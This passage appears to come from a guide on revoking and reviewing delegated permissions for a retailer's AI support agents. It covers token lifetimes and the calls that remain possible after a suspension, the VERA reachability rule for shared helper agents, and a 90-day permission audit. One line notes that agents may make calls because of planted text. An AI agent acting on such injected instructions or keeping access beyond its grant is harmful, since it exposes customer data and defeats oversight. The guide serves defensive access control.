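In one set of simulated tests, scheduled work still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority. Two runs that also had a fence rejected the work. The tests used no real outside services, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. If a provider offers no way to block or check its pending work, the retailer should record the outcome as unknown.

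### How many calls remain after revocation

The support agent makes up to 20 calls a minute. If the servers don't check for revocation, it can keep calling until its token expires. In the worst case, the authorization server issued the token just before the suspension:

| Token lifetime | Further calls, at most | Renewals per server in an 8-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1,200 | 8 |
| 15 minutes | 300 | 32 |
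| 5 minutes | 100 | 96 |

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a proposal for revoking delegated access, use the same calculation but add the time a revocation takes to spread:

```
further calls = calls per minute × (token lifetime + delay)
```

If the suspension reaches the authorization server two minutes late, the server can issue one more token in that time. The limit for 5-minute tokens then rises from 100 calls to 140.

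A thief may also make calls faster than the agent does, so the limit holds only if the server caps the rate. If the token gives access to every customer, 1,200 calls could expose 1,200 records, but if it is tied to ticket 4821, they would all return the same customer's data.

Frequent renewal takes little computing power. If 100 employees each use the three servers, 5-minute tokens require 28,800 renewals in an 8-hour shift, or one a second. The larger drawback is that agents depend more on the authorization server. A 10-minute failure of that server would stop every agent that uses 5-minute tokens, but only about a sixth of those with 60-minute tokens if their expiry times are evenly spread.

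Checking the token with the authorization server on every call would shorten the exposure further, but it would also delay each call and stop the agents if that server fails. The retailer could keep Carol's 15-minute tokens for reading and drafting and require a live check only for actions such as refunds.

### When two agents share a helper

Suppose the warehouse also has a returns agent, which works for an employee called Dan and uses the same order checker as the support agent:

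```
Alice → support agent → order checker → parcel company's agent
Dan   → returns agent → order checker
```

The retailer now withdraws the support agent's grant to the order checker. If it shuts down everything below that grant, Dan's work stops too, although nobody withdrew his authority. The retailer could also shut down too little. If Dan's path didn't exist, the parcel company's agent should lose access as well, but the agent would keep it if the retailer searched only its own registry.

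VERA defines the right answer by asking which agents a valid chain of grants can still reach:

```
agents that lose access = agents reachable before
                          − agents reachable after removing the grant
```

In the example, the order checker and the parcel company's agent both remain reachable through Dan, so neither loses access. If the retailer withdraws both grants to the order checker at once, it must remove both before working out who loses access. If it worked out each removal separately and combined the results, it would revoke nobody, because the other path would still be intact in each calculation. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have lost access in about 21% of cases.

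Liu and colleagues also ran workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant. Revoking everything below the grant gave the right result in only 35.7% of cases, and it cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where another path remained. Revoking only within one organisation gave the right result in 49.0%. The researchers designed the workflows, so these rates don't show how often the mistakes occur in companies.

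VERA assumes that any one valid path is enough, so it would give the wrong answer if the order checker needed approval from both agents. It also doesn't deliver the revocation to other companies.

Even when the order checker keeps its access, it must stop using tokens that came through the support agent. Zhu and Wang require it to switch explicitly to a grant that doesn't depend on the withdrawn one, because the old authority could otherwise survive through the shared agent. If an attacker has taken over the order checker itself, the retailer should suspend it, even if other paths still give it access.

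### Reviewing what the agent still needs

Permissions also accumulate without an incident. By the review on 1 March 2027, Carol may have approved several additions to the original four tools. She can compare each permission with the audit log for the previous 90 days:

| Permission | Use | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The four original tools | Every working day | Keep |
| `add_note` | Every working day | Keep |
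| `search_mailbox` | None | Remove |
| `search_customers` | Once, for a product recall | Remove, and grant on request |
| The right of `support-db` to delete rows | None | Remove |

A review of the tool list alone would miss the last row, because it isn't one of the agent's tools. The six agencies recommend regular audits of privilege changes, which would show when the account gained the right and who granted it.

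An agent may use a permission it doesn't need, since the log also includes calls it made because of planted text or without a good reason. Carol should read a sample of the calls made under each permission she keeps and check whether a narrower limit would have allowed them all.

Lack of use is also weak evidence that a permission is unnecessary when the task is seasonal. A review of December to February includes the Christmas returns but misses tasks done only in summer, so Carol should ask the team before removing a permission it may need once a year.

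For a product recall, the agent may need `search_customers` within minutes. Carol can keep an approved procedure in which a named person grants the scope through a token that expires after an hour, with no refresh token. This follows the agencies' advice to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them. The team should rehearse the procedure twice a year.

After removing a permission, Carol should watch for refused calls over the next few weeks and ask staff what they were trying to do. If several employees needed `search_mailbox` for real tickets, she can restore it but limit its results to messages to or from the customer on the ticket.
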